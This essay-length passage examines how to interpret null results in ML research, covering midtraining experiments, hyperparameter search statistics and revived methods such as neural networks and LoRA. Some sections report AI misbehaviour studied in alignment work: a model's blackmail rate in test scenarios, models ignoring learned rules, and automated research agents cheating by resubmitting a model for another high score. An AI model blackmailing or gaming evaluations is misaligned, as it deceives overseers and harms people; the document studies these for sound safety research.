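The control copy is also needed to judge how much of midtraining's effect disappeared. The same 164 profit examples lowered the control's Charter-following from 37% to 5%, so they had a strong effect even without any midtraining to overcome. The effect of midtraining is the gap between the two copies, which shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. Part of that drop could be a floor effect, because both rates are now low. Comparing odds instead of percentages reduces this problem. The Charter copy's odds of following the Charter were about 15 times the control's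 after ambiguous fine-tuning, and about three times the control's after the profit examples. Most of the effect therefore disappeared, although "erases", the word Baines and colleagues use in their summary, is a little too strong for this model.

That conclusion is much too strong for the opposite experiment. The Coin copy chose the cheapest crew in 92% of decisions, but in only 46% after fine-tuning in which 2% of the examples favoured the Charter. The control copy, given the same examples, chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time, so the Coin documents still made a difference of 37 points. The researchers note that this was the only case in which a midtrained model strongly resisted the conflicting examples.

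### Testing several doses and sizes

A dose-response test repeats an experiment with different amounts of the intervention. If the intervention works, larger doses should usually have larger effects, at least up to a point. If the effect stays near zero as the dose grows, it is harder to argue that the dose was too small. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed the Charter.

| Model and midtraining tokens | Charter copy, ambiguous examples | Control, ambiguous examples | Charter copy, 2% profit examples | Control, 2% profit examples |
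|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 50 million | 12 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 1 million | 18 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 5 million | 39 | 29 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 19 million | 49 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million | 65 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90 | 37 | 13 | 5 |

If Baines and colleagues had stopped at 1 million tokens with the 12-billion-parameter model, they would have found no benefit, because the Charter copy was three points below the control. At 50 million tokens, with the same kind of documents and the same fine-tuning examples, it was 43 points above. The first result would have been a false negative caused by too small a dose.

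In the columns for the profit examples, by contrast, the gap between the copies of the 12-billion-parameter model never exceeds three points, even though the largest dose is 50 times the smallest. This is reasonable evidence that a larger dose within this range would not have protected the model. For GLM-4.5-Air, increasing the dose from 190 million to one billion tokens raised Charter-following only from 13% to 17%.

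Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions but only one training run, so it is less certain than the number of decisions suggests. The control copies give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The 27-billion-parameter controls were trained on four different amounts of unrelated text and on nothing about the Charter, yet their Charter-following after ambiguous fine-tuning ranged from 26% to 43%. Variation between runs could easily explain a ten-point gap between two single models, but not a 50-point gap.

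The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, is the clearest null result in the study. After ambiguous fine-tuning, its Charter copies stayed within three points of their controls at 1, 5 and 50 million tokens. The same models followed the Charter 94% to 96% of the time after fine-tuning on examples that demonstrated it directly. This positive control shows that the model could learn to follow the Charter and the test could register it, but midtraining at these doses did not produce that behavior.

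Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining never influenced the 4-billion-parameter model, but their full results include an exception. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the Charter, the copy midtrained on 50 million tokens of Charter documents followed it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. This result comes from a single run and may not replicate. If it does, the small model had learned something from the documents that ambiguous examples were too weak to bring out, and the null result would be partly due to how the researchers elicited the behaviour.

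### Rules that the examples never showed

Midtraining would be most useful for behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate in later training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on assignments that always followed the Charter, but only five of its seven rules ever decided the outcome. On those five rules, the control copies and the Charter copies both scored close to 100%. This ceiling hides any contribution from midtraining, so a study that tested only the demonstrated rules would have found no effect.

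The other two rules left room for an effect. With GLM-4.5-Air, the control copy chose correctly on them 19% of the time and the Charter copy 53%. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%. Baines and colleagues describe this as weak generalisation, which is fair if the aim is a model that reliably follows every rule. But reporting the GLM result as a null would be a mistake, because 34 points is a large gain over no midtraining. The 11-point gain in Gemma is less certain, given how much single runs can vary.

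Much of the benefit seems to come from worked examples inside the documents. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Charter-following after ambiguous fine-tuning was 22% for the control, 65% with the usual documents, and 37% when the researchers replaced the worked examples with the same amount of description. Descriptions alone therefore produced about a third of the gain, so behaviour that nobody can demonstrate may be harder to teach this way.

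The effect also depended on the method of later training. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training rewards the good ones, on a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. They report that Charter midtraining raised Charter-following by 34 points with ordinary fine-tuning, although their full results table implies a gain of 20. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and both the Charter and control copies shifted toward choosing the cheapest crew.

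Rewards rose during the reinforcement learning, so the small gain was not due to a failure of that training. The model had also retained material from the documents. When the researchers let it reason in writing, the Charter copy often considered ideas from the Charter, and sometimes quoted phrases it could only have read in midtraining, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The control in this comparison is weaker than in the others, because it had 50 million tokens of midtraining and the Charter copy had 190 million.

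### Why Anthropic found benefits

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, report much better results with related methods. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. The results with ambiguous examples confirm this in another setting. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Its rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%.

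Kutasov and colleagues also ran a manipulation check. Models could have memorised the constitution without acting on it, so the researchers compared how well each model recalled it with how that model behaved. Models that remembered more also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. The check succeeded only partly, because the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

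Their experiments show how easily a weak implementation could have produced a near-null result. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave in pursuit of a goal, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A smaller dataset, in which the AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, however, this dataset lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%. A team that never thought of that step might have concluded that training on ethical advice does almost nothing.

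Baines and colleagues concede that their setup may not be the best available, since they based it on public descriptions and expect that leading developers have more effective methods. This reasonable caveat limits their conclusion to the kind of midtraining that outsiders can reproduce. Kutasov and colleagues likewise warn that other organisations may find that undocumented details matter. But, as with Neptune and Vulcan, anyone who blames the documents should say what was wrong with them and predict how well training on better ones would hold up against the 164 profit examples.

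The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they paired midtraining with different later training. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning to make the model harmless, which supported what the documents taught, and the benefits lasted. The 164 profit examples in the other study worked against the midtraining. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps when later training fully specifies the desired behaviour and is fragile when it does not.

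Experience at Anthropic also gives some reason to doubt that better methods remove the problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That judgement covers alignment training in general, so it is only indirect evidence about midtraining. A more direct test would be to give a model Anthropic's documents and then fine-tune it on data in which 2% of the examples reward breaking the constitution. If the model kept its principles while a control copy lost them, the fragility in the Charter experiments would probably be specific to that implementation. If both lost them, better documents would look much less promising as a remedy.

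## How much tuning effort a failure has to reflect

Training can change a model and still do little good because the team chose poor settings. The fine-tuning team tried only one combination. A manipulation check can show that this combination had little direct effect, but not what another would have done. The team has to try other combinations to find out, and how much a null result means depends on how thoroughly it searches.

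### The chance of finding settings that work

Call one complete choice of settings a configuration, counting the random seed as part of it. Suppose that a share q of the configurations in the team's search range works, meaning that each of them cuts false reports by at least 5 points. A randomly chosen configuration fails with probability 1 − q, so n independent random choices all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one that works is therefore

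P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of configurations that work | 10 tries | 59 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |

If 5% of configurations work, a team that gives up after ten tries will have missed them all 60% of the time.

The formula also gives an upper limit on q after n failures in a row. With 95% confidence, q is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. The limit is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten, and 5% after 59. Xu and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a model's answers. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a 2.3% chance of solving it on each attempt, so they avoid calling such problems unsolvable.

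The size of q depends largely on how many settings have to be right. If only two settings matter and each must lie in the correct fifth of its range, q is 4%. If six matter, q is 0.2⁶, or one configuration in 15,625, and a random search would need about 47,000 tries for a 95% chance of success. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) met a similar case in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, where they tuned six settings of a language model. Nearly all configurations inside a region covering 15% to 25% of each setting's range did well, and results worsened quickly outside it. They found that region in about 1,500 runs with an automatic tuner that used earlier results to choose what to try next.

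The formula assumes that the tries are independent random draws from a fixed range, but people rarely tune that way. An experienced researcher starts near settings that worked before, which makes each try more likely to succeed. But researchers often then change one setting at a time, so a bad value for a setting they haven't changed yet can spoil every attempt.

If 5% of configurations work, trying 59 gives a team a 95% chance of including at least one that works, but the team also has to recognise the success. With 300 prompts per model, it has only 37% power to detect a 5-point fall. If each working configuration produces a fall of exactly that size, the team's chance of detecting at least one in 59 tries drops to 67%.

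### Results as a function of budget

Methods usually work to a greater or lesser degree, so a single share q leaves out a lot. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend plotting the expected score of the best configuration against the number of configurations tried. Let F(v) be the share of configurations that score v or less. The best of n scores v or less only if all n do, so

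P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

If v is the threshold for "works", F(v) is 1 − q and this reduces to the search formula. Averaging over all values of v gives the expected best score. A researcher who has already run 50 random configurations can estimate that score for every n up to 50 without more training.

Dodge and colleagues drew these curves for two ways of grading the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to ten configurations, but a neural network did better with larger budgets. They also compared training a pretrained component, ELMo, further on the new task with leaving it fixed. Leaving it fixed was better with six hours to a day of computing, as earlier researchers had concluded, but further training was better with ten days. A team with one day would have reported, correctly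 for its budget, that further training did not help.

Readers often can't tell which part of the curve a result comes from. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the ranges searched.

The curve always seems to level off near the end because the estimate can never exceed the best score the researcher saw, so a flat curve is not evidence that more searching would be useless. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also shows that the original estimate is too low on average. It resamples the available runs and can pick the same run twice, so a budget of n can contain fewer than n different runs. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 runs, this bias made the better of two networks look like the worse one at budgets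 of 20 to 25. The paper's correction averages the best score over all sets of n different runs.

### Two honest searches, opposite conclusions

The range of the search can matter more than its length. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, compared two algorithms for training an image classifier. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all of a network's parameters, while Adam adapts the step to each parameter. They first repeated a well-known study that had tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD performed better. Then they also tuned epsilon, a normally tiny constant in the divisor that Adam uses to scale its steps, and the difference disappeared. Both searches were honest, and in neither case did the confidence intervals show that the result depended on which settings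 were tuned.

The reversal is a little less damning than it sounds. When Cooper and colleagues followed the improvement to larger values of epsilon, they settled on a range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². An epsilon that large dwarfs the adaptive part of the divisor, so Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. Their wider search showed that Adam can match SGD when it stops adapting its steps, but not that adapting them helps.

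To guard against conclusions that reverse when the tuning search changes, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who has a limited time to choose search ranges, pick random seeds and discard unwanted results. A conclusion is safe if the demon could not have produced the opposite one in that time. They prove that this holds for a procedure that splits one long random search into several groups and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof assumes a limit on how much the permitted search ranges can differ.

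In practice they used a looser version, with 200 runs per algorithm and repeated majority votes among random subsets of those runs. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD outperforms Adam, which was enough to draw a conclusion if they required 75% agreement, but not 80%.

Cooper and colleagues guarantee that the groups' conclusions will be consistent, but not that they will be true. If every permitted range leaves out the settings that work, all the groups will agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between groups makes an unlucky draw a less likely explanation for a null result, but it can't rule out a badly chosen range. Cooper and colleagues suggest widening each range until performance starts to get worse at its edges. If the fine-tuning team got its best result at the highest learning rate it tried, it should try higher ones before reporting a failure.

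### Equal effort for the method and the baseline

When a null result comes from comparing two methods, its meaning depends on how much each was tuned. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the less-tuned method wins, tuning it more would not change the result, but if it loses, the cause could be either the method or its smaller tuning budget. So "no better than the baseline" counts against a method only if it was tuned at least as much as the baseline.

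Melis and colleagues showed how much unequal tuning can distort a field's conclusions. By 2017, several newer designs for language models had beaten the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text one word at a time. The researchers used the same automatic tuner on the LSTM and two rivals, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which was designed by an automated search. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, on a standard collection of news text. Lower is better, and the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

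| Design | Best earlier result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

With the new tuning, the LSTM went from last to first, while the highway network gained much less. Melis and colleagues think this is most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily, and they describe heavy tuning as nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They could not rule out that their own setup favoured the LSTM. They checked for lucky runs by retraining the best configurations with new seeds, and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable.

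In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other. They tested 100 random configurations of each of seven versions on every dataset. A "bad" version with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget, and no version consistently beat a version introduced in the original 2014 GAN paper.

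After tuning, the claims of general superiority no longer held, but some real differences remained, and they depended on the data. The score here measures distance from real images, so lower is again better. On photographs of faces, a version called WGAN GP scored 30 and the 2014 version scored 55, but on handwritten digits WGAN GP scored 20 and the 2014 version scored 7.

The number of tries is only a rough measure of tuning effort. Some methods have more settings to tune or need more compute per run, and a popular baseline benefits from years of other people's experience. A safety technique that nobody outside one laboratory has used starts at a disadvantage, even if a paper tests 50 configurations of both it and the baseline.

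### Successes that come from many tries

More tuning also makes a lucky result more likely. If a method does nothing, each test at the usual threshold still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall in false reports. With 59 independent tests, the chance of at least one such fall is 78%. With 300 prompts per configuration, the best-looking of 59 useless configurations will, on average, show a false-report rate about 5 points below its true rate, which is as large as the smallest effect the team cares about.

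If 5% of configurations cut false reports by 5 points, 59 tries at 37% power will produce on average 1.1 genuine successes and 1.4 false ones. The team can't tell them apart from the search results alone. It has to retest the apparent successes on prompts that weren't used to choose them, preferably after retraining the models with new seeds.

The winner's curse is the gap between a winner's score on the data used to select it and its performance on new data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for searches over prompts and other ways of using a model. After the search, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of test items in two. They use one part to weight the candidates by score and the other to measure the weighted mixture's performance, then average over the splits.

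This correction can make the estimate too low. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a candidate that scores 60% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 50%, so the estimate is close to the plain average of the shortlist. If one candidate is much better than the rest, a team that deploys it can expect better performance than the estimate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted rule may perform differently from the tuner's own choice. A team with one clear winner can measure that candidate's performance more directly with a fresh test.

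A remedy for false successes can itself be a product of chance. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as newly learned if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. When they applied this rule to two evaluations of the same untrained model, the model appeared to have learned 7 of 25 previously unsolved competition problems. Each of the seven had been solved only once, so requiring two correct answers removed them all.

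But that fix worked only for the comparison that had prompted it. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still falsely detected learning on 5.8% of the unsolved problems, and on 13.6% in the worst case. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a statistical test against eleven pooled evaluations, which gave no false detections on held-out evaluations. The luck here came from sampling answers rather than from choosing among configurations, but in both cases the result needs to be confirmed on data that was not used to set the rule.

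### Automated researchers and a day of expert work

AI agents can now search much further than a small team would. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented and tested training methods. They worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, with five agents spending up to 48 hours on each. Every method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

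The agents proposed about 1,600 methods, from 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) to 221 for sycophancy. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three, no human idea both passed the check on general capabilities and scored above zero.

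The researchers wrote proposals, which the project team implemented, and never saw a result they could learn from, so the comparison was not between a day of human experiments and a day of automated ones. A method had to improve every one of three to five benchmarks to score above zero, so a score of zero did not always mean no effect. Chen and colleagues also note that the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

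The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the automated gains were not just luck. But the project also produced some clear false successes. When agents optimised a single test of resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but 2% and −12% on two related tests. A monitor also flagged 39 methods for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model to get another chance at a high score.

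A null result after a day of expert work is only weak evidence that training can't fix a failure. Human experts proposed about four ideas per failure, and at least one idea worked on four of the seven failures. If every idea had the same chance of working, that chance was very roughly one in five. Someone who is 40% confident that training can fix a certain failure should therefore drop only to about 36% if one such idea fails in a test with 80% power.

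A day of actual experiments would be worth more. One GPU can complete sixteen 30-minute runs in eight hours. If 5% of configurations work, 16 random tries have a 56% chance of finding at least one. If 1% work, the chance is 15%. An expert who learns from each result should do better, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much better.

It is harder to tell whether the failed ideas themselves would have worked with more tuning. Chen and colleagues started 30 further searches from the human ideas, and these searches did about as well as those started without them. But the agents could abandon an idea after a fair try, so a good final score does not show that the original idea worked. The results are stronger evidence that a failure can be fixed than that any particular technique can fix it.

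More attempts also help little if the search excludes the methods that work. In one version of a sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agents could choose the examples freely and tried more methods than in any other version, but they closed only 4.5% of the gap. They closed 18.7% when they could also use self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restriction. Each version was a single search, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, someone who saw only the first version, with its more than 150 attempts, might have concluded that training barely reduces sycophancy.

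When search is cheap, a claim that no affordable version works needs more tuning behind it. Chen and colleagues report that each agent costs $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, plus computing. Eight hours of an expert's time cost them $1,200. For small models and short training runs, a team can now afford far more than one day of work. The comparison is less favourable when a single run takes weeks.

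### When "you did not try hard enough" stops being an excuse

A technique's supporters can always ask for one more configuration to be tested. Such requests aren't unreasonable, since some abandoned methods turned out to work with better settings, but they need a limit.

A team can limit how many working configurations it might have missed by fixing its tuning budget before the experiment. The fine-tuning team could write down the range of each setting and commit to testing 59 random configurations on 900 prompts each, which gives 80% power to detect a 5-point fall. It could then retest any apparent success on 1,500 fresh prompts, which gives about 95% power. If no configuration passes both tests, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of the configurations in that range work. With only 300 prompts per configuration in the first test, that limit would be about 14%.

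A supporter can still reply that the working configurations are rarer than that, or lie outside the range searched. If one configuration in 300 works, another team would need about 900 random tries to be reasonably sure of finding one, and many teams would consider the method impractical even if it can work. If the range was wrong, the supporter should be able to name a better one. These disputes are easier to settle if supporters and critics agree on the tuning budget and range before either side knows the result.

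Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for these rescues. He accepted that scientists protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it. He called a change progressive if it leads to new predictions and at least some of them turn out to be true. If the change only explains away the last failure, the research programme is degenerating. By this standard, proposing Neptune was progressive and proposing Vulcan was not.

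Suppose a supporter blames the team's null result on a learning rate that was too low. If that is right, the model should still misreport on its own training tasks, and a tenfold higher rate should reduce false reports on new prompts. The team can check both predictions. If both hold, the team has learned something about the method. If the model already reports honestly on the training tasks, the explanation is probably wrong. If the supporter then blames the examples, and after another failure the size of the model, without predicting anything that comes true, the team has less and less reason to continue.

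Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected that this test has no time limit. A degenerating programme might recover next year, so the test never shows when to stop. Lakatos conceded that people may rationally stay with such a programme, provided they are open about its record. The objection is less serious for a team with limited money, because its budget can set the limit. The team might allow three rescues of 20 runs each, require a written prediction before each rescue, and move on if none of the predictions comes true.

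## Machine learning methods that were abandoned and later revived

Machine learning has some good examples of Feyerabend's point that a failing programme may later recover. Researchers now know roughly what went wrong in each, so we can ask how much a careful reader could have worked out at the time.

### Neural networks, 1969 to 2012

A neural network consists of simple units that add weighted signals and switch on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, had a grid of input points, a layer of "association units" with fixed connections to those points, and an output unit whose weights the machine learned. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such a machine can compute. Many people took it as proof that neural networks were a dead end.

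The actual proofs are narrower. The best-known example is exclusive-or, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. For a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ to compute it, four conditions must hold:

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The first three imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth, so no weights work. The general form of the problem is parity, which means determining whether the number of active input points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every input point. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 input points and at most 40 connections per association unit, so no amount of training could have made it compute parity over its whole grid.

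But the proofs do not cover networks that also learn the weights of a hidden layer between input and output. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, shows that researchers already knew in the early 1960s that such a layer could overcome some of these limits. For exclusive-or, one hidden unit is enough if it switches on only when both inputs are on and then cancels their effect on the output. At the time, nobody had a good procedure for learning the weights.

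Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about these larger networks. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem, so a reader in 1969 could have seen which part was proved and which was a guess. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this opinion the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, accepts that the book demonstrated much less than people thought and adds that more than half of it concerns things perceptrons can do. He also admits that some hostility was behind the research, because he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting funds and effort.

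The book was not the only reason people left. According to Olazaran, two of the main groups had moved to other work by the mid-1960s, after failing to find an adequate way to train networks with several layers. He argues that nothing in the book was compelling in itself and that the controversy ended through a social process. His argument is persuasive for the book's opinion about larger networks but not for its theorems, which would be true regardless of who won the controversy.

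The missing procedure was backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error. It became widely known in 1986, but its early results were modest. Papert describes a network that needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn exclusive-or, a task with four possible inputs. He remarks that believers could cite this as proof that neural networks were alive, and sceptics could reply that they were barely alive.

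The case became much clearer in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, using graphics processors. Nobody in 1969 had that much data or computing power, and even a careful reader could not have known how much would be needed. Such a reader could reasonably doubt that neural networks would soon be useful, but would have been wrong to think someone had proved them useless.

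### Deep networks and the starting weights

Backpropagation works in principle for any number of layers, but through the 1990s and 2000s researchers found networks with many layers very hard to train from random starting weights. Many concluded that ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, was inadequate. Instead, they first trained the layers one at a time, or used more elaborate methods that also use the curvature of the error.

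Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, got gradient descent to work by changing two things. They chose the random starting weights more carefully, and they used much more momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next:

v ← μv − ε∇f(w), then w ← w + v

Here w stands for the weights, ∇f(w) for the gradient of the error, ε for the learning rate and μ for the momentum. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their original size, which is 10 times when μ is 0.9, a common value, and 1,000 times when μ is 0.999, the highest value they tried.

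On one task, which required a deep network to compress and reconstruct images of curves, the training error was 0.48 without momentum and 0.074 with the best momentum setting. The starting weights mattered even more. Halving their scale raised the error to 16. A team that happened to choose the smaller scale would have seen training fail completely, and the result would not have shown that the starting weights were the cause.

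The deep networks that people had trained with gradient descent did badly even on their own training data, which suggests a problem with the training method rather than poor generalisation. In 2010, James Martens trained similar networks from random starting weights with a curvature-based method. This was in effect a positive control. It showed that such networks could learn the task, so the earlier failures were evidence only about gradient descent as people were then using it.

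### Plain gradient descent for language models

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum gained a bad reputation for a second time when several studies found that it trained language models far more slowly than Adam. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, attribute this to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update. They tested sizes from 1 to 4,096 on a model with 30 million active parameters, and tuned each optimizer separately at every size. At batch size 1, plain SGD was about as good as Adam, and the gap grew as the batches got larger.

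Marek and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because large batches allow fewer updates for the same amount of text, so each step has to be bigger. In their view, a big step relies on predicting the error far from the current weights, and doing that well takes a more sophisticated optimizer.

They also traced one earlier failure of small batches to a single setting. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a constant called β₂ controls how quickly old gradients fade from it. With the common value of 0.95, a gradient's influence halves after about 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 sequences at batch size 512 but fewer than 14 at batch size 1, so the average becomes very noisy. To keep the same memory in terms of text, the researchers change β₂ along with the batch size:

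new β₂ = old β₂^(new batch size / old batch size)

If the half-life of Adam's second-moment average is held fixed in tokens, reducing the batch size from 512 to 1 raises the decay rate β2 from 0.95 to 0.9999. In a repeat of an experiment where batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, adjusting β2 this way removed the difference without any further tuning.

The result for SGD is less clear in larger models. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD at batch size 1 matched a version of Adam at batch size 512. But the researchers tried four learning rates for SGD and used published default settings for Adam, because tuning every optimizer would have taken too much compute. In a model with 124 million parameters, where they tuned the learning rate of both, SGD was slightly worse. So plain SGD is much better than its reputation, but these comparisons don't show that it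 equals an equally tuned Adam at larger scale.

Training with very small batches is also not always practical, because it leaves much of the hardware idle. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which can be millions of tokens on a large cluster. Plain SGD is most useful where memory is scarce, because it stores no running averages.

Earlier papers had reported that SGD does not need momentum when batches are small, and that the advantage of sophisticated optimizers shrinks as batches get smaller. One of the studies that found SGD much worse than Adam had tried no batch smaller than 64. Someone who read these papers together could have guessed that smaller batches were worth trying, although most of the encouraging evidence came from image models or very small networks.

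### LoRA and a learning rate ten times too low

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that needs relatively few computing resources, has been popular since 2021 and was never abandoned. But many researchers gave up the idea that it could do as well as full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Marek and colleagues, for instance, wrote in 2025 that LoRA often does worse.

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

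W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Later in 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported that LoRA can match full fine-tuning. The company's researchers tried many learning rates for each method and found that the best one for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit across 14 models). According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people who switch to LoRA often keep their old learning rate. If the fine-tuning team did this, its null result could also be due to a learning rate that was too low.

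The other common mistake was to add LoRA only to the attention layers, which move information between words, as the original 2021 paper recommended. Thinking Machines got much better results by including the other large layers, where most of the weights are. The number of trained weights does not explain the improvement, because in one model LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRA on the other layers alone when each version trained about 250 million weights.

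The result holds only if the added weights can store the information in the dataset and the batches are not too large. In supervised training, small adapters fall behind once they reach their capacity. When the company Baseten (2025) tested this on summaries of medical consultations, adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 kept up. Large batches still hurt performance at higher ranks.

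Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity. Thinking Machines estimates that a model learns at most about one bit from each attempt, since it receives a single score at the end. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for their 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights. In their experiments, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning.

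The finding that LoRA does "as well as" full fine-tuning is itself a null result, which calls for an equivalence test. The researchers did not set a margin, and they say the two methods match in reinforcement learning within the precision that noisy training allows. They mostly compared prediction error and rewards, so the models could still differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that LoRA leaves new structures in the weights that full fine-tuning does not, and that these structures cause some forgetting of earlier training. That difference could matter to a safety team that needs to preserve a model's other behaviour, even if the two methods score the same on the new task.

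A careful reader could have known much of this. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues reported a similar tenfold difference in learning rates and found that adding LoRA to the attention layers brought no benefit beyond adding it to the other layers. But their paper was titled *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, and the tenfold difference was in a supplementary figure.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

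Opinion on process rewards has changed twice. A process reward scores each step of a model's reasoning, while an outcome reward scores only the final answer. Safety researchers are interested in process rewards because a model rewarded only for its answers may reach them by reasoning that nobody would approve of.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone, using grade-school math problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome feedback needed fewer human labels, so readers who cared only about answers could conclude that scoring the steps was not worth the trouble. But achieving a low rate of faulty reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. The best system reduced the share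 of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the previous best.

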